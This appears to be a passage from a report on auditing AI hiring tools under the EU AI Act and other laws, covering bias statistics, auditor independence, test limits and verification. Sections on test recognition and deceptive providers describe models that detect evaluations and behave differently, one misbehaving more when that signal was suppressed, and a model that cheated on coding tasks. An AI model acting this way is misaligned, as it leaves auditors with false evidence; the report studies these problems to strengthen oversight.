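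Finally, the auditor runs new tests that the vendor hasn't seen. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on the auditor's test items. They also suggest hiding recognisable data among the items so that an auditor can detect whether a model has learned from them. If the vendor rents its model from an AI company, the items also pass through that company's servers, so the auditor needs the same promise from it.

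### A bias check on shortlisting

From April to June, 1,000 men and 800 women applied through the tool, which shortlisted 300 of the men and 192 of the women. The impact ratio divides the women's selection rate by the men's:

(192 / 800) / (300 / 1,000) = 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80

The usual threshold for this ratio, four-fifths or 0.80, comes from US employment guidelines. The AI Act sets no threshold. New York City's bias audits of hiring tools also report impact ratios. The CV tool appears to meet the 0.80 threshold exactly. If it had shortlisted one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.796 and the tool would have failed.

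The ratio would also come out differently with another 1,800 applicants. Statisticians usually calculate the uncertainty of a ratio on its logarithm, because a ratio can't fall below zero and its errors are lopsided. The standard error of the logarithm is

√(1/192 − 1/800 + 1/300 − 1/1,000) ≈ 0.079

The natural logarithm of 0.80 is −0.223. Adding and subtracting 1.96 × 0.079, or about 0.155, gives a range from −0.379 to −0.068. Converted back into ratios, the 95% interval runs from about 0.685 to 0.935.

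This result leaves it unclear whether the tool meets the threshold. The data are compatible with a tool that shortlists women 70% as often as men, which would clearly fail, and with one that shortlists them 90% as often, which would clearly pass. If the true ratio were 0.85 and the proportions of men and women stayed the same, the auditor would need about 11,300 applicants for a typical interval to lie entirely above 0.80, more than six times as many as applied from April to June.

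The whole interval lies below 1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between men and women. A report that says only "passed the four-fifths test" would leave this out.

Even a real difference in overall rates doesn't show that the tool treats women worse, because women may have applied more often for vacancies where the rate is low for both sexes.

| Vacancies | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Rate for men | Rate for women |
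|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less competitive | 200 of 500 | 64 of 160 | 40% | 40% |
| More competitive | 100 of 500 | 128 of 640 | 20% | 20% |
| All | 300 of 1,000 | 192 of 800 | 30% | 24% |

Here the tool shortlisted men and women at the same rate in each group, and the overall ratio is 0.80 only because most of the women applied for the more competitive jobs. The auditor should therefore compare applicants for the same vacancy. But even equal rates could hide discrimination against the women if they were better qualified on average.

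To test whether gender itself affects the score, the auditor can make two versions of each of 400 CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and rank both against the same competitors. For example, the tool might shortlist only the man in 30 pairs, only the woman in 12, and give both versions the same result in the other 358. If the name made no difference, the 42 unequal pairs should split about evenly, and chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in 100 tests. This is better evidence of unequal treatment than the impact ratio, because only the names differ within each pair. But the test measures only the effect of names, and the tool might also mark down career gaps, which could affect women more often.

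A similar check of shortlisting rates by ethnic origin requires sensitive data. The Omnibus lets deployers as well as providers use such data to find and correct bias, so the employer can now run the check itself if it has no other way to find the bias.

### Writing the findings and following them up

Brundage and colleagues want an audit report to state its scope, what the auditor left out and why, the conclusions and the reasoning for them, and recommendations. For the CV tool, the report might state that the impact ratio was 0.80, that the data don't show whether the true ratio is below the threshold, and that in paired tests a woman's name lowered a CV's chance of being shortlisted. The vendor should have a chance to correct factual errors before the report is final, and the auditor should record the vendor's objections. A public summary can leave out confidential details if the auditor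 confirms that the summary is fair.

The report should also state how much assurance it provides. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels. At the lowest, the auditor spends a few weeks on one system, mostly with black-box access, and largely takes the company's statements on trust. At the second, the auditor spends months, interviews staff and reproduces some of the company's tests. This can uncover sloppy work and selective reporting, but probably not a careful fraud. The two highest levels aim to detect deliberate deception, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered the third at least very difficult and the fourth infeasible.

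If the vendor corrects the effect of names, the auditor should test the new release with fresh CVs, because the vendor may have adjusted the tool to the old ones. The findings on release 4.2 no longer hold once the vendor replaces the model or rewrites the scoring instructions. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when one of them changes. A notified body's certificate can remain valid for years, but the Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification and lets the notified body suspend the certificate if the system stops complying.

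### What public authorities can demand

A public authority has legal powers to obtain access without negotiating for it. Article 74 lets the market surveillance authority ask for remote access to the vendor's documentation and data sets. The EU's general rules on market surveillance also let it inspect premises unannounced and obtain products under a false identity. An inspector could therefore pose as an employer, subscribe to the CV tool and test it without the vendor's knowledge.

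The Act treats access to source code as a last resort. Google took a similar position in 2021, when, according to Casper and colleagues, it told EU legislators that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. For the CV tool, leaving source code until last does little harm, because the code would show how the software extracts text and combines it with the scoring instructions, but not what the model learned. Access to the model's weights might reveal more, but Article 74(13) doesn't mention them.

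The AI company may hold information that the authority needs about the language model. If the authority can't get this information despite every appropriate effort, and can't finish its investigation without it, Article 75(3) lets the authority request it from the Commission's AI Office. The AI Office must then supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

The AI Office would normally supervise the tool if the AI company had built both the model and the tool. Article 75a, which the Omnibus added, lets the Office inspect the company remotely or on site and order it to explain its system, give access to it, and keep data that might serve as evidence. If national law requires a court's permission for an on-site inspection, the court may check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but not whether it is necessary. The Office can act on a complaint, appoint independent experts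 and auditors to help, and recover its costs from a company that broke the rules. It must publish its decisions on non-compliance, with the company's name and any penalty, so the public would learn more from such a case than from most private audits.

Article 77 gives authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, access to any information or documents kept under the Act that they need for their work. If the bookkeeper complained to an equality body, it could request them through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the material from the vendor or employer if necessary. Before the Omnibus, the equality body could request documents itself. The change spares companies duplicate requests, but the equality body now depends on another authority, which must act "without undue delay" and has no fixed deadline. If the documents don't settle whether the tool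 discriminates, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test, which must closely involve the equality body.

### Independence, competence and payment

The CV vendor pays its outside auditor, so the auditor has an incentive to please it. Making the fee independent of the result helps, but the auditor may still hope for next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues point to the audit failures at Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Other fields often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. Auditors of the most capable models may be unable to stay below such a limit because so few companies develop those models. Auditors of hiring tools should find this easier, since they can work for many vendors.

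The paper also recommends waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, public disclosure of financial ties, and a ban on lead auditors holding shares in the company they audit. Because many experts own such shares, the paper would let those who disclose their holdings contribute in a limited role. It calls for research into ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the audited company. For example, vendors could pay into a common fund, and a body that represents employers and applicants could choose the auditor.

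Under the Act, a provider of a biometric system that needs a notified body may generally choose any of them, which encourages it to look for a lenient one. A notified body that refuses or withdraws an approval must tell the others, so the provider can't quietly try again elsewhere. For systems that the AI Office supervises, the provider instead applies to the Commission, which assigns the assessment to a notified body at the provider's expense. This second arrangement seems better because the provider pays the assessor but doesn't choose it. The Commission could extend it to hiring tools if it ever requires outside assessment of them.

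An independent auditor also has to be competent. An auditor who knows the law but not statistics might report the ratio of 0.80 as a pass, and a statistician unfamiliar with hiring might combine all the vacancies. Few people have every skill an audit needs, so Brundage and colleagues propose teams of specialists under a lead auditor who is responsible for the whole report. They cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors have to sign their findings.

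Those who hire auditors can't easily tell a careful audit from a careless one. In the United States, a public oversight board inspects the auditors of listed companies, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI audits. It could check an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and comparing their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also want legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow recognised practice. Without it, auditors may refuse to audit the riskiest systems for fear that a company will sue them over an unfavourable report.

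## What an audit of a complex model cannot establish

Even a competent, independent auditor can reach only limited conclusions about a model like the one in the CV tool. Two runs on the same CV can give different scores, explanations of a score may be wrong, and without access to the weights the auditor can't look for causes inside the model. If the vendor solved these problems, the auditor would still have examined only some applications on certain dates, while the employer wants to know about the applications it will receive next year.

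### Rare failures

Suppose the auditor wants to know how often the software scrambles a CV's text before the model scores it. The auditor submits 3,000 CVs, compares the extracted text with the originals and finds no failures. This doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the tool fails on a share p of CVs, and one failure doesn't make another more likely, the chance of seeing none in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the auditor can't reject with 95% confidence is the one at which a clean result would occur 5% of the time:

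(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 clean tests, the bound is one failure in 1,000 applications. The employer receives 20,000 applications a year, so the clean result is compatible with about 20 scrambled CVs a year. There may be far fewer, or none, but the test can't establish that. To lower the bound to one failure a year, the auditor would need 60,000 clean tests, three times the employer's annual applications.

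As in the vendor's accuracy test, related cases provide less evidence than independent ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that test designers usually generate prompts from a modest number of templates. If the auditor made 50 of the 3,000 CVs from each of 60 templates, and failures within a template had a correlation of 0.1, the bound would rise to roughly 0.6%, or nearly 120 failures a year. Kaur warns that this correction is only a first approximation.

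Kaur also calculated how often a model that produces harmful output in response to one request in 1,000 would pass publicly available safety tests. Such a model would pass AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, 59% of the time. It would still pass a test with 2,100 items, the size of the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined, 12% of the time.

The bound applies only to cases like those in the test. If all 3,000 CVs had a single column, the tool could scramble every two-column CV and the auditor would see no failure. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, however, so the comparison doesn't show how well the test prompts match the real attacks they are meant to imitate.

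A skilled search for failures can be far more informative than extra tests of the same kind. In one of Kaur's examples, a team can bring out harmful behaviour in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If an unsafe model failed on one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one on one in 2,000, a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds as much. But readers can weigh the team's clean result only if they know how often the team succeeds on models already known to be unsafe, and according to Kaur almost no laboratory reports this.

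*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce an unwanted behaviour, instead of only recording whether it did, and extrapolates from the riskiest queries. Its method could predict the emergence of such behaviours across up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested. This is a considerable gain, but extrapolating from tested queries seems unlikely to help with kinds of input that the test left out.

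Clean tests provide little evidence about the rarest harms. Kaur compares two candidate models, one twice as likely as the other to cause a given harm. If the riskier model causes that harm less than about once in 72,000 requests, Kaur calculates that even 100,000 independent clean tests can't halve the odds that the audited model is the riskier one. For such harms, Kaur recommends other kinds of evidence instead of larger tests.

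### Uses that nobody has listed

The auditor of the CV tool knows that a CV and an advert go in and a score comes out. The general-purpose model behind the tool accepts any text, and people use such models to draft contracts, write software and ask about chest pain. Nobody has a complete list of these inputs to sample from, or of the harms to look for. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that an auditor could prove the absence of misconduct only by trying every possible input.

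Good results in one kind of use don't reliably carry over to another. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes earlier research in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to misbehave more widely. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, the model looked well behaved in chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

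A model's behavior can also depend on how people access it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested how ChatGPT models respond to users with delusions. The same model behaved very differently in the chat product and through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses, although OpenAI presented the two as identical or very close. Auditors often use the API because it is easier to automate, so they may miss behavior that ordinary users see.

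A provider can reduce the problem by claiming that its system is suitable for fewer uses. The vendor can describe the CV tool as suitable for ranking applicants for office jobs, make the software reject other input, and ask the auditor to check only that claim. The AI company can't narrow its model this way without giving up the generality its customers pay for. It can add tests for each new use it learns about, but some users may already have been harmed by then.

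### Findings that expire

An audit finding about release 4.2 no longer holds once the vendor changes the model or the scoring instructions. It can also become invalid if the employer connects the tool to a program that looks up applicants' former employers, even though the release stays the same.

The applicants can also change while the tool stays the same. Suppose the tool misreads 1% of single-column CVs and 10% of two-column ones. If 5% of applicants use two columns, it misreads 1.45% of all CVs. If a popular CV-writing program raises that share to 30%, it misreads 3.7%.

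Outsiders often can't tell when a system has changed. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked chatbots to assess an ethnonationalist piece of pseudo-science and recorded how far they endorsed it. In October 2025, Grok 4's scores through its web interface ranged from 10 to 92. Two weeks later they were all between 70 and 75, with no documented change of version. Scores through the API averaged 24.8 both times, so an auditor who used only the API would have missed the shift. The paper attributes it to a configuration change, though it found no official documentation of one.

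Further training can alter a model in ways that don't show in its usual answers. Kaplan trained two small models on medical advice, part of it subtly harmful. One of them reasons before it answers, and its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training data was harmful. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, its answers grew steadily worse as the harmful share increased. A company might well shorten a model's reasoning to save money without suspecting that this had invalidated a safety finding. Kaplan caused the damage deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary updates have this effect.

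The vendor can slow the decay by using a fixed version of the model and having the auditor repeat the tests. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) shows this method and its main difficulty, which is that a model may no longer be available to retest. The researchers had audited how four models' assessments of business pitches varied with the founder's gender, origin and university. By the second round, only one of the four was still available under the same name. They sent it the same prompts, so that any difference could not come from the questions, and repeated the tests separately over five weeks to judge how much its answers normally vary.

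Repeating this kind of audit every quarter would suit the CV tool, although a fault introduced the day after one audit could affect three months of applicants. Repeated audits suit AI agents less well. Janssen argues that agents need more oversight than a one-off audit, because they choose their steps while running and keep producing behaviour that no auditor has seen.

### Models that recognise a test

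Some models can detect when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves differently during a test, the results don't describe its normal behaviour. A model that identified the auditor's pairs of CVs as a bias test might score the man and the woman alike and still treat real applicants unequally.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) presented 12 models with 746 records of conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each came from a test. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. The study asked the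 models directly, so the scores don't measure how often a model considers the question unprompted.

Models' ability to tell when they are being tested may partly be recognition of the format of well-known tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) varied format and context separately across 5,733 prompts. The best open model then scored only 0.622, and several that had done better than chance on ordinary chat data fell to about 0.5. This is encouraging for auditors, because they can change a test's format more easily than its purpose, but the result may not hold for the strongest commercial models.

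Reading what a model writes is a poor way to find out whether it has noticed a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could distinguish tests from ordinary conversations using the activations of six open models. These internal signals rarely matched what the models wrote, and a grader model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of the models' answers.

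That last figure depends heavily on the grading. For the fully trained versions of one model family, about 3% to 6% of answers showed some sign of awareness when graded on a scale of 0 to 3, but 57% to 67% did on a scale of 0 to 100. A reported rate of awareness therefore means little without the grading instructions. In June 2026, Anthropic described evaluation awareness in its own model Claude Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized". It also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 put such awareness into words significantly more often than earlier models.

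A model's awareness that it is being tested can make it look safer or more dangerous than it is, or make little difference. Heidari and colleagues review experiments in which models that reasoned about being tested refused more requests or took fewer covert actions, and one in which such reasoning had little effect. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that awareness can make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests if it sees no real consequences. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), earlier research found that both the size and the direction of the effect differ between models. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, discusses experiments in which Anthropic weakened some of the internal signals linked to suspecting a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then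 mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs so often included statements that it was being tested. This seems the right decision, since a score would have looked more informative than it was.

Li and colleagues recommend that developers report how recognisable each test is alongside its result. Auditors can also build their tests from real cases. This is easier for the CV tool than for a chatbot, because the auditor can alter a few details in real CVs and submit them among ordinary applications. The auditor still can't prove that the model did not detect the test.

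### Different answers for auditors and users

A company can also deliberately give auditors different results from those its users get, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. Researchers who study how much an auditor can learn in that situation usually assume that the auditor asks for decisions on a number of cases, and that the company must then stick to those decisions but may change its decisions on any other cases.

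How much an audit can establish depends on the model. If the vendor used a scorecard with four features, the auditor could work out the whole rule from a few answers. If the model is flexible enough to fit any data, its answers about 500 applicants don't limit what it can do with the next one. Godinot and colleagues prove that for such models, no method of choosing test cases does better than picking them at random. In their experiments with common models for tabular data, the more flexible ones were also harder to audit reliably.

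*Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) calculates how much unfairness a dishonest company could add after passing an audit. Larger audits reduce the amount but don't eliminate it. With real models, the amount stayed below the theoretical worst case, which assumes a company with unlimited computing power. These results don't measure how many companies try this.

An auditor who relies on one interface reaches a conclusion about "the compliance of the interface, not the platform" (*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, 2023). One remedy is a second source of evidence. For the CV tool, the auditor can compare the test results with scores in employers' own records, which the vendor did not produce for the audit. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists other defences, including hiding the test cases in a larger set. *Manipulation-Proof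 Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) develops a design that makes inconsistent answers harder to give and easier to detect.

All of these defences assume an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* considers what happens if the company and its auditor collude, and proposes dividing the audit among several parties. Without that division, the public has to rely on the rules about auditors' independence.

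### Criteria the law leaves open

More evidence doesn't help if nobody has decided what the audit should establish. Suppose recruiters consider 30 of 100 male applicants and 20 of 100 female applicants qualified, and the CV tool shortlists exactly those 50 people. The impact ratio is 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67, which is below the four-fifths threshold. The vendor could raise the ratio to 1 by adjusting the tool to shortlist 25 of each, but the tool would then leave out at least five qualified men and shortlist at least five women whom the recruiters consider unqualified.

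An auditor can report both sets of figures accurately. Which version is fair depends on whether fairness means equal rates for both groups or equal chances for equally qualified people, and on whether the recruiters' idea of "qualified" is biased. The AI Act contains no rule for settling these questions. Verma and colleagues find a similar gap for explainability, for which the Act gives auditors no specific rules or techniques.

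"Safe enough" has the same difficulty. Kaur shows that the number of clean tests a regulator should demand depends on how much worse it considers releasing an unsafe model than delaying an acceptable one, and somebody has to make that judgment because it can't be derived from statistics. A regulator that considers the release 100 times worse, and before testing thinks the model equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable, needs 915 clean tests to rule out a harm rate of one in 100 in favour of half that rate. For a harm rate of one in 1,000, it needs 9,204.

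Harmonised standards may eventually settle some of these questions. Until then, an auditor can report results against several criteria. But legislators, authorities or courts should decide how much unequal treatment or risk is acceptable. If they don't, the vendor or its auditor will decide, perhaps without disclosing that they made a choice.

### Monitoring, access to internals and cryptographic proofs

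Continuous monitoring uses real job applications and continues after the audit, so it helps with outdated findings and unrepresentative tests. It works best for faults that leave a trace, such as extracted text full of nonsense. A wrongful rejection leaves no such trace, because nobody finds out how well the applicant would have done the job.

Monitoring also has limited precision. Kaplan first measures how much two sets of answers from an unchanged model differ by chance. His method can then reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points with a modest number of questions. A monitor with that precision could detect that the CV tool had begun to favour one group markedly, but not that the rate of scrambled CVs had risen from one to five in 1,000.

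Secure access to a model's internals can reveal changes that don't show in its answers. While the reasoning model in Kaplan's experiment kept giving normal answers, readings of its internal state shifted steadily with the share of harmful advice. Godinot and colleagues also conclude that regulators need more than black-box access. But an unusual internal reading doesn't show what harm will follow, and an auditor who inspects the weights can't be sure that the company will keep using them after the audit.

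Cryptographic proofs address this last problem. Before the audit, the AI company publishes a digital seal on the model's weights, and the auditor examines the sealed model. Later, when the tool scores an application, the company's computers also produce a proof that the sealed model computed that score from that application. The employer can check the proof against the seal without seeing the weights. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a system of this kind. It hides the weights from auditors but doesn't hide the input from the AI company, which would still see the applicant's CV.

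*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes such proofs about single outputs from proofs that a company trained its model on the declared data and proofs that a finished model has a certain property. All three take a lot of computation, because the computer has to prove that an enormous number of arithmetic operations were done correctly. *DiFR* (2025) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove the calculation of one token by a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

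Proofs have become faster since then, partly because newer systems prove less. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a sealed model performs on texts chosen by the auditor. For 512 tokens, roughly the length of a one-page CV, the proof took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion. Checking it took less than half a second. These times cover only some of the model's operations, so a complete proof would take longer.

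*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports one run on a much larger model, Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, using proofs for a sample of its layers. It also reports that most of the proving time comes from the weights and little from the length of the text. On a model with 1.1 billion weights, doubling the text from 8 to 16 tokens raised the proving time only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds. One proof can therefore cover many requests, which would suit a tool that scores 260 applicants for the same vacancy. However, Llama 2 dates from 2023, and companies would have to adapt these methods to the newest models they sell.

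A company can save more by proving only some of its outputs. *IMMACULATE* (2026) argues that a company gains from secretly using a cheaper model only if it does so for a substantial share of requests. If the company swapped the model for 5% of applications, proofs for 60 randomly chosen ones would expose it about 95% of the time. The sample size comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the 5% rate. Random checks give much less protection against a company that wants to treat one particular applicant differently.

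*From Models to Services* (2026) surveys methods for verifying that a provider runs a model as claimed, and only one of them works without the provider's cooperation. That method compares the service's answers with those of a reference copy of the model, and in tests it typically detected an alteration about 77% of the time. A vendor that rents a closed model from a provider has no reference copy, so it can only compare the service's current answers with earlier ones.

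Even a perfect proof would show only that the audited model produced the score. If the audit missed a bias, the biased scores would still come with valid proofs. *Seal, Then Sample* adds that the proof covers a version of the model converted for this purpose, so someone has to check separately that this version behaves like the advertised one. The proof also doesn't cover how people use the scores, such as when a recruiter stops reading after the first 30 applications.

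### Whether limited audits are worth requiring

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that ChatGPT-5 behaved very differently in early October than in mid-August, through the same API. It concludes that safety testing is "practically for naught", since the model people use may differ from the one testers examined the day before. This is a strong argument against relying on a single audit, but a weaker one against audits in general, because the researchers discovered the change by testing the model twice. Kaplan points out that the provider can switch the API name the researchers used to an updated model, so a customer with a fixed version would have had more protection.

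An audit may also reassure people more than it should. Verma and colleagues quote a 1993 description of auditing as turning something untrustworthy into "a form that auditors and the public can be comfortable with". They present this comfort as a benefit, but it would be harmful if the CV tool still marked down career gaps. An employer that trusts a certificate might let its recruiters read fewer of the low-ranked applications, so more people like the bookkeeper would depend on the score alone.

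Kaur accepts much of the criticism of safety tests but rejects the conclusion that they are nearly worthless. If a fault affects 1% of cases, 299 independent tests have a 95% chance of revealing it. Kaur compares AI testing with early drug trials, which were often too small to reveal serious side effects. After disasters such as thalidomide, drug trials continued but had to be large enough and follow a plan registered in advance.

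Kaur's position is more convincing for a hiring tool. The faults that matter most, such as lower scores for women's names or career gaps, affect many applicants, so a modest-sized audit can find them. The critics have a better case when the harm is rare and catastrophic, such as a general-purpose model helping someone make a biological weapon. A clean result may then reassure people even though the test was unlikely to detect the danger.

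Kaur examined nine public reports on leading models and found only one result that gave exact figures for both failures and tests. None of the reports gave enough information to adjust for related prompts. Readers therefore can't calculate what a clean result rules out, so a law that requires audits should also require auditors and developers to publish these figures.

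## How other laws set these duties and how far they are obeyed

The AI Act's duties for hiring tools do not start until December 2027, so evidence on whether organisations obey such duties has to come from other laws. New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of hiring tools since July 2023, and the EU has required yearly audits of the largest online platforms since 2023. Canadian federal departments have had to publish impact assessments since 2020. The other laws in the table are newer or have not started to apply.

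| Law and status in December 2026 | Trigger | Records | Audit | Test disclosure and recipient | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, SB 26-189; applies from 1 January 2027 | A tool materially influences a consequential decision | Kept for three years | None | Notice and explanation to the person affected | Attorney general |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act; in force since January 2026 | "High-impact" uses such as hiring and lending | Documents showing the safety measures taken | None | Safety results for the largest models, to the ministry | Ministry orders; fines up to 30 million won |
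| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making; in force | A federal department automates all or part of a decision | Impact assessment; record of decisions | Peer review from level II | Assessment and review summary, to the public | Treasury Board; no fines |
| New York City, Local Law 144; enforced since July 2023 | A tool replaces or "substantially assists" a hiring or promotion decision | None beyond the audit | Yearly, independent | Summary on the employer's website; notice to candidates | City agency; up to $1,500 per violation per day |
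| California, SB 53; in force since January 2026 | Models above a computing threshold; most duties need $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework | None | Report on each new model, to the public; risk summaries to the state | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York State, RAISE Act; applies from 1 January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | None | Much as in California | Attorney general; up to $3 million for repeat violations |
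| EU, Digital Services Act, Article 37; in force | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Risk assessments | Yearly, independent | Audit report to the Commission and the public | Commission; up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

### Colorado and other US states

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The original law would have required organisations using high-risk systems to manage the risks and carry out impact assessments. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026. After a federal lawsuit, the attorney general confirmed he would not enforce it while a replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026)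 attributes the change to worries about overregulation, which the EU's decision to delay its own AI Act had reinforced.

The new law drops the impact assessments. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists their replacements: disclosures to consumers, an explanation after an adverse outcome, a right to correct data, and meaningful human review. Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* adds that organisations using such tools must keep records for three years.

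If the bookkeeper had applied for a job in Denver, she could learn why the CV tool ranked her low and ask a person to look again. But the employer would no longer have to check in advance whether the tool ranks women lower than men. She couldn't tell this herself, because her explanation would cover only her own application. An investigator could find out later from the three years of records, if someone had a reason to investigate.

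In May, Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a pending lawsuit by xAI, the company behind Grok, could delay the law. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected it to start on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's privacy rules on automated decisions.

*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes two other states that regulate AI in hiring without requiring audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and has required them to tell employees when they use AI, although the state has postponed its detailed rules on the notice. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, also relies on notices. It lets courts consider an employer's bias testing in discrimination cases, so testing a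 tool may help the employer in court.

### South Korea and Canada

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's Annex III, it lists sensitive uses, including hiring and loan screening. A company with a system in one of these fields must manage the system's risks, provide for human oversight, and be ready to explain results and the main criteria behind them as far as technically possible. It must also keep documents showing that it did so. A company that is unsure whether the law covers its system can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT, whereas an EU provider must decide for itself.

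A company that neglects its records risks a fine only if it also ignores an order to correct the problem. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The government promised not to fine anyone for at least the first year, so it is too early to judge compliance from penalties.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments, not companies. Before a department deploys a system, it answers a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which converts the answers into a percentage of the maximum risk score. The scale is divided into four equal ranges, one for each impact level.

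| Level | Score | Expected impact | Peer review before use | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, easily reversed | None | The system |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, likely reversible | At least one expert source | The system |
| III | 51–75% | High, difficult to reverse | At least one expert source | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | At least two expert sources | A person |

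The questionnaire also awards points for precautions. If a department earns at least 80% of these points, it may take 15% off its risk score. Suppose a department's own CV tool scores 55%, which puts it at level III. With enough precautions, the score falls to about 47% and the tool moves to level II, so a person no longer has to make the final decision. The reduction gives departments a reason to take precautions, but a few generous answers can also remove the requirement for a human decision. Publishing the assessment is the main protection against this, because outsiders can then dispute the answers.

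### Frontier developers and federal pre-emption

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

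These reports go to the public, though developers may redact them, whereas reports under the Code of Practice go to the EU's AI Office. The law doesn't require anyone outside the company to check them. According to GLACIS's *US state AI laws·New York* (2026), the RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold and takes effect in January 2027. The act follows SB 53 closely but shortens the incident reporting period to 72 hours. Neither law would affect the vendor of the CV tool, though both could apply to the AI company that supplies the tool's model.

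Congress has not passed a law that overrides these state laws. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, but an executive order can't repeal a state's statute. Six months later, states were regulating AI more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

Two federal drafts would go further. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one, a House proposal by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. For three years, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The limit on state laws threatens SB 53 and the RAISE Act much more than Colorado's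 or New York City's laws, which regulate how organisations use AI.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. In late September, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) described Congress as unlikely to act on AI before the November elections. Until Congress acts, companies have to plan for the state laws that start in January.

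### What New York City requires

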